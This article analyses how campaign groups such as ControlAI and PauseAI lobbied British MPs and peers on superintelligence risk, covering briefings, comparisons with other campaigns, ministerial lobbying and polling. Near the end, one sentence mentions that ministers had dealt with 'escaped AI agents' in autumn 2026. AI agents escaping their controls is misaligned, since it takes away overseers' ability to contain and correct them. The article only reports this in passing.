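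García Martínez tries to suggest a next step early in her briefings, ever since a parliamentarian interrupted her halfway through one to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" ControlAI has helped members with debates, and Lord Fairfax thanked it in the Lords for helping him prepare his speech, which Parallel Parliament reproduces. It also had parliamentary lawyers help write a bill on frontier AI, which it gave to Downing Street and offered to any MP willing to introduce it. It then advised on Sobel's shutdown amendment, drafted his bill, and published the September letter supporting it.

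### Briefings and constituents' emails

By May, ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings with legislators or their staff. About 48.5% of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. That suggests roughly 80 signatures came from meetings and about 45 from people who signed by email or before a meeting. The conversion rate is high, but it covers only people who agreed to a meeting about AI, who were presumably more open to the subject than those who ignored the email.

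Much less is known about constituents' messages. In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, Andrea Miotti, the group's founder, counts more than 160,000 messages to British and American lawmakers from over 30,000 people, but doesn't give separate figures for the two countries. A post co-written by lgonza on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good, reports that ControlAI's British subscribers had sent over 10,000 emails. If all of these had gone to MPs, each would have received about 15 over more than a year, while one Labour MP says he gets more than 500 emails a week.

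The post estimates that these emails alone produced five to ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. By that measure, a briefing was far more productive than an email. ControlAI gives constituents more credit on its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, where it says lawmakers support the campaign "in part, because they have received thousands of messages from people like you". Both accounts could be right if, as García Martínez believes, emails made members more willing to accept a meeting. But ControlAI has a reason to credit emails on that page, since it is also using the page to get visitors to send one.

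Three full-time staff therefore seem to have achieved more than thousands of email writers. But ControlAI's figures compare a half-hour conversation with a message that takes a minute to send, so a constituent's own visit to an MP may still be useful. A constituent can have the same kind of conversation, and also has a vote to offer.

### Was it faster than other campaigns?

The forum post compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, chosen for their variety. It lists how many politicians each campaign had recruited, how long this took, how many staff worked on it, and whether the campaign began with advantages such as famous supporters or founders with friends in Parliament. ControlAI had recruited about 94 legislators a year, or 31 per staff member working on Parliament. The post concludes that this was among the fastest and most efficient results in the group, and that giving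 ControlAI more money would probably be among the best ways to reduce the risk of extinction.

The authors acknowledge that they are not independent of ControlAI. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI also supplied part of the data and commented on a draft.

The comparison also mixes different kinds of politician, and counting only MPs changes the ranking. ControlAI's figure of 94 politicians a year includes peers and members of devolved legislatures, while the figures for two of its main rivals include only MPs.

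| Campaign | What members did | MPs | Time | MPs a year | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Signed a statement | About 46 | 16 months | 35 | About 3 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | Supported the bill | 192 | 5½ years | 35 | 1 to 2 |
| People's Pledge, for an EU referendum | Supported a referendum | 87 | 12 months | 87 | 3 to 5 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | Signed an early day motion | 412 | 3½ years | 118 | 10 to 20 |

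On this count ControlAI recruited MPs no faster than Zero Hour, which had fewer parliamentary staff, and less than half as fast as the People's Pledge. If peers are included, it recruited 70 parliamentarians a year to Zero Hour's 45. It also had a harder subject. Voters and newspapers were already arguing about Europe in 2011, and Parliament had passed a climate law before Zero Hour existed, whereas many of the politicians ControlAI met had never heard of superintelligence. Its record is therefore good for a small group with an unfamiliar cause, but not exceptional.

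The paper rates ControlAI's request as demanding because it calls for specific and somewhat controversial regulation of a technically complex subject. In some ways, though, the statement is easy to sign. It reports what scientists have said and calls on the government to do something Labour had already promised. It doesn't contain the word "ban", and signing it doesn't oblige anyone to vote for a bill or defy the whips.

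Some signatories do want a ban. Des Browne, a former defence secretary, argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that Britain should prohibit superintelligence at home, then build a coalition of countries to prohibit it worldwide. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who helps lead the campaign, gave Ahmed a definition of success in July that does not require a ban: serious investment in British AI, formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, and "guardrails".

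### Canada, Australia and PauseAI's local groups

ControlAI used the same method in Canada, where one staff member met about 100 legislators in nine months. More than 30 have supported its campaign. Miotti credits this work with leading to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk, where he and a colleague testified alongside several well-known researchers. Unlike signatures, hearings put evidence on the record and let members question it. But Canada's government still has not proposed rules for how developers train frontier models.

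In Australia, campaigners relied more on experts' public support than on private briefings. Before the 2025 election, Australians for AI Safety organised an open letter asking for a national AI safety institute and a law with mandatory guardrails. By the end of that year they had the institute, which placed no duties on companies, but not the guardrails. Ministers promised a regulator only after the Medicare breach.

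PauseAI, which wants a worldwide pause on developing more powerful AI, tries to build a movement of volunteers. Its British branch cost about £100,000 a year when its director wrote *One year of PauseAI UK*. Local groups give a standard talk, recruit people for protests and try to get as many members as possible into a meeting with their MP. The director would like 20 volunteers in every constituency who would all meet the MP together, but doesn't report how many such meetings have taken place.

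The national organisers have better-documented results. In August 2025 more than 60 British politicians signed PauseAI UK's open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The letter accused the company of breaking its safety commitments. *Time* magazine first reported the letter and established that the AI Security Institute had not received Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release. A few months later, the institute did get early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The letter and the article may each have contributed to this change, but Google also had its own reasons to stay on good terms with the institute.

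PauseAI UK also proposed the Westminster Hall debate that Iqbal Mohamed led in December 2025, sent every MP a memo beforehand and drafted some of the speeches. It then asked MPs to amend the cyber security bill so that AISI would be told about attacks that used AI in new ways. MPs debated a similar amendment in June 2026. So PauseAI's most visible achievements in Parliament, like ControlAI's, came from a few organisers working directly with MPs, though its volunteers may have helped to get those MPs interested.

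### What ministers hear

These campaigns mostly reach backbenchers and peers, while companies concentrate on ministers. Official records from October 2024 to the end of 2025 show at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with companies or other supporters of the industry, according to the forum post. The technology department held 314 of them, nearly five a week, and industry voices there outnumbered all others by 8.7 to one. Google and DeepMind had 37 meetings with the department, while ControlAI had about one meeting with a minister in any department.

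Ministers are supposed to meet the companies their policies affect, and a count of meetings doesn't show what anyone agreed to. The comparison also depends on a judgement about which organisations count as industry. It is still worrying for campaigners, because a company that persuades one minister to drop an AI bill doesn't need to persuade 84 Labour MPs.

Companies also offer investment and jobs that ministers want. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), about 80% of Britain's working data centre capacity is in London, industrial electricity costs three times as much as in the United States, and the thousands of jobs promised to the north-east of England have yet to arrive. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in July that countries have only a short time to decide whether they will shape AI or "get shaped by it", and a minister who believes this will hesitate to annoy investors.

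The economic argument doesn't always favour the companies, though. Berger complains that Britain is "completely reliant on American and Chinese AI models", and wants both public investment and limits on superintelligence. That position may appeal more to a Labour MP from the north-east than a ban alone.

### Extinction or harms that people can see

Other campaigners want MPs to focus on what AI is already doing. LabourList's *The political stakes of AI are rising, and Labour needs answers fast* (2026) lists opponents of data centres, artists angry about copyright and parents worried about their children. The Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, objects to the Home Office's use of AI in the asylum system, for example to summarise interviews with people fleeing persecution. In *Invite your MP to ORG's event on AI in immigration* (2026), it asked supporters to email their MPs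 about a meeting in Parliament on 13 October. The page's counter showed 95 emails out of a target of 200. The meeting competed for MPs' time with Liam Byrne's committee, which questioned the frontier developers on the same day.

Critics of campaigns about extinction risk have long argued that talk of a future catastrophe distracts politicians from people AI is harming now, and suits companies that present their products as immensely powerful. PauseAI replies that the dangers lie on a single spectrum, and that people who worry about losing their jobs may come to worry about extinction too. In February 2026 it marched through London with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with existing harms. About 300 people took part, half from each group.

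MPs often combine the two. Parallel Parliament's record of Mohamed's debate includes a speech covering both a cyber-attack in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude against about 30 targets and people whose psychotic symptoms had begun or worsened in connection with AI. But the two kinds of campaign can need different laws. For example, a ban on superintelligence would not help an asylum seeker affected by the Home Office's software, and rules on how the Home Office uses that software would not restrict the training of a model. PauseAI UK has looked for common ground in a law that would make developers liable for harm, which its director considers the most useful AI law Britain could realistically pass soon.

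One problem for ControlAI is that an ally that wants to pause all frontier AI evidently doesn't expect a ban in the near future. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, doubts that any one country could pass such a law. Browne replies that a national ban would be a start, and that no government benefits from a system that nobody can control. García Martínez says that campaigners should compromise on details but not on essentials. The warnings about the word "extinction" proved wrong, and she concludes that campaigners shouldn't soften their central message just because a few people dislike it.

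A fairer complaint is that members who signed ControlAI's statement calling for regulation now appear on its website while it campaigns for a ban. But the group asked for support separately when it published the September letter. Just over 70 MPs and peers signed that letter, compared with 93 for the May statement, so some members may well have noticed the difference.

According to a summary of The Guardian's *Scores of UK Parliamentarians Join Call to Regulate Most Powerful AI Systems* (2025), ControlAI's supporters include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn has given money to many groups concerned with human extinction, and critics such as the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt argue that a few rich donors have made this movement look larger than it is. Tallinn was also an early investor in Anthropic, so he would presumably lose money if ControlAI succeeded.

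García Martínez defends advocacy by pointing to the other side's resources. She cites a count of 299 federal lobbyists working for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in the United States in 2024, and up to $200 million for American election campaigns. This is a good reason for ControlAI to exist, but MPs can't use these figures to judge how many people the group speaks for, and polls are better evidence of that.

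### What the polls show

ControlAI commissioned the most quoted British poll from YouGov. Perrigo (2025) first reported it in *Brits Want to Ban ‘Smarter Than Human’ AI*, and Slashdot's *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows* (2025) summarises the results.

| Poll | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for ControlAI, early 2025 | 2,344 adults | A law making developers prove that systems are safe before release | 87% in favour |
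| The same | 2,344 adults | A ban on developing "smarter-than-human" AI | 60% in favour |
| The same | 2,344 adults | Whether technology bosses will act in the public interest on AI regulation | 9% trust them |
| YouGov | 1,287 adults | Whether AI could eventually threaten humanity | 75% concerned |
| King's College London, May 2026 | 2,000 adults | AI's effects on the economy | About 70% worried |

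Support varied with the wording of the question. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* reports 73% support for halting the "quick development" of superintelligence, 13 points more than for the ban. Some people apparently want companies to slow down but not to stop for good. The poll also found 74% in favour of making AISI a regulator and 71% in favour of licences for developers. As reported, none of these questions mentioned a drawback, such as losing access to the newest models, and support might fall if they did.

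Although ControlAI chose the subjects, people also expressed worry in polls by others. In YouGov's poll of 1,287 people, 29% were very concerned that AI could threaten humanity and 45% were somewhat concerned. In Diffusion.Au's *UK Compass*, a survey of 2,911 adults in December 2025, people were worried about AI and wanted it controlled. They may worry more about jobs than extinction. In King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), about six in ten people thought AI would destroy more jobs than it created, and one in five expected it to cause civil unrest. Horton (2026) reports in *Fear outweighs optimism as Britons brace for AI-driven job disruption* that the same study found strong support for tighter regulation and government-funded retraining.

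There is little sign so far that AI decides votes in Britain. When the ONS, the national statistics office, asked people in June 2026 to name important issues facing the country, 88% chose the cost of living, 78% the health service and 70% the economy. According to mySociety's *WriteToThem Insights*, the leading subjects of campaign messages to MPs in the summer of 2025 were Gaza, climate policy and digital identity cards. If MPs lost so few votes from constituents who disagreed with them about Brexit, they are unlikely to lose more over AI.

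Most of this evidence predates autumn 2026, when AI became a bigger subject in British politics. By 4 December, PoliticsHome had published *Where Are The Political Dividing Lines Being Drawn On AI?* (2026), on how the parties differed. If the parties offer voters clearly different AI policies at the next election, AI could start to affect votes, because people would no longer have to choose between their party and their opinion on AI.

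### After Jacob Coxon resigned

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (making AI do what people intend), put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Ed Davey, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, questioned Burnham in the Commons about a report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. YouGov published an article that month headlined *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*.

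The letter supporting Sobel's bill appeared on 11 September. The next day International Business Times UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026) put the letter and an Anthropic insider's warning in the same headline. ControlAI had been preparing for months, though readers could easily have taken the letter for a response to the warning. The group had its 125 signatures in May and had been offering MPs a draft bill since well before the summer. Coxon's resignation can't explain that preparation, but it may explain why more newspapers covered the letter and why some hesitant members signed.

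Ministers did not change their policy that month, and their answer to Goldsmith on 28 September still left existing regulators to oversee most AI. They sounded more worried in October and November, but by then they had also dealt with escaped AI agents, difficult talks over access to models and a cyber-attack on a government department. Any of these could have influenced them more than a resignation in San Francisco or a letter from backbenchers.

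According to the forum post, ControlAI must have been a major cause of politicians' interest, because legislators in other countries had not spoken out about extinction in such numbers. That is plausible for the signatures, which ControlAI collected one by one. The comparison with other countries is weaker evidence of its effect on the wider debate, because British politicians already had more reasons than most to be interested. Britain held the first international AI safety summit, set up the first national institute to test models and is home to Google DeepMind.

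García Martínez herself credits outside events, particularly sexual deepfakes and the speed of AI progress. Frightening news stories also make MPs more likely to accept a briefing, and MPs who have been briefed know what to ask when the next story breaks.

ControlAI could test this with its own records. It knows which members agreed to a briefing and when each briefing took place. It could compare the members it had briefed before the September warnings appeared with those who had agreed to a briefing but were still waiting. If the first group asked more questions about AI that month, the briefings probably made a difference, since both groups had seen the same news and were interested enough to accept a briefing.
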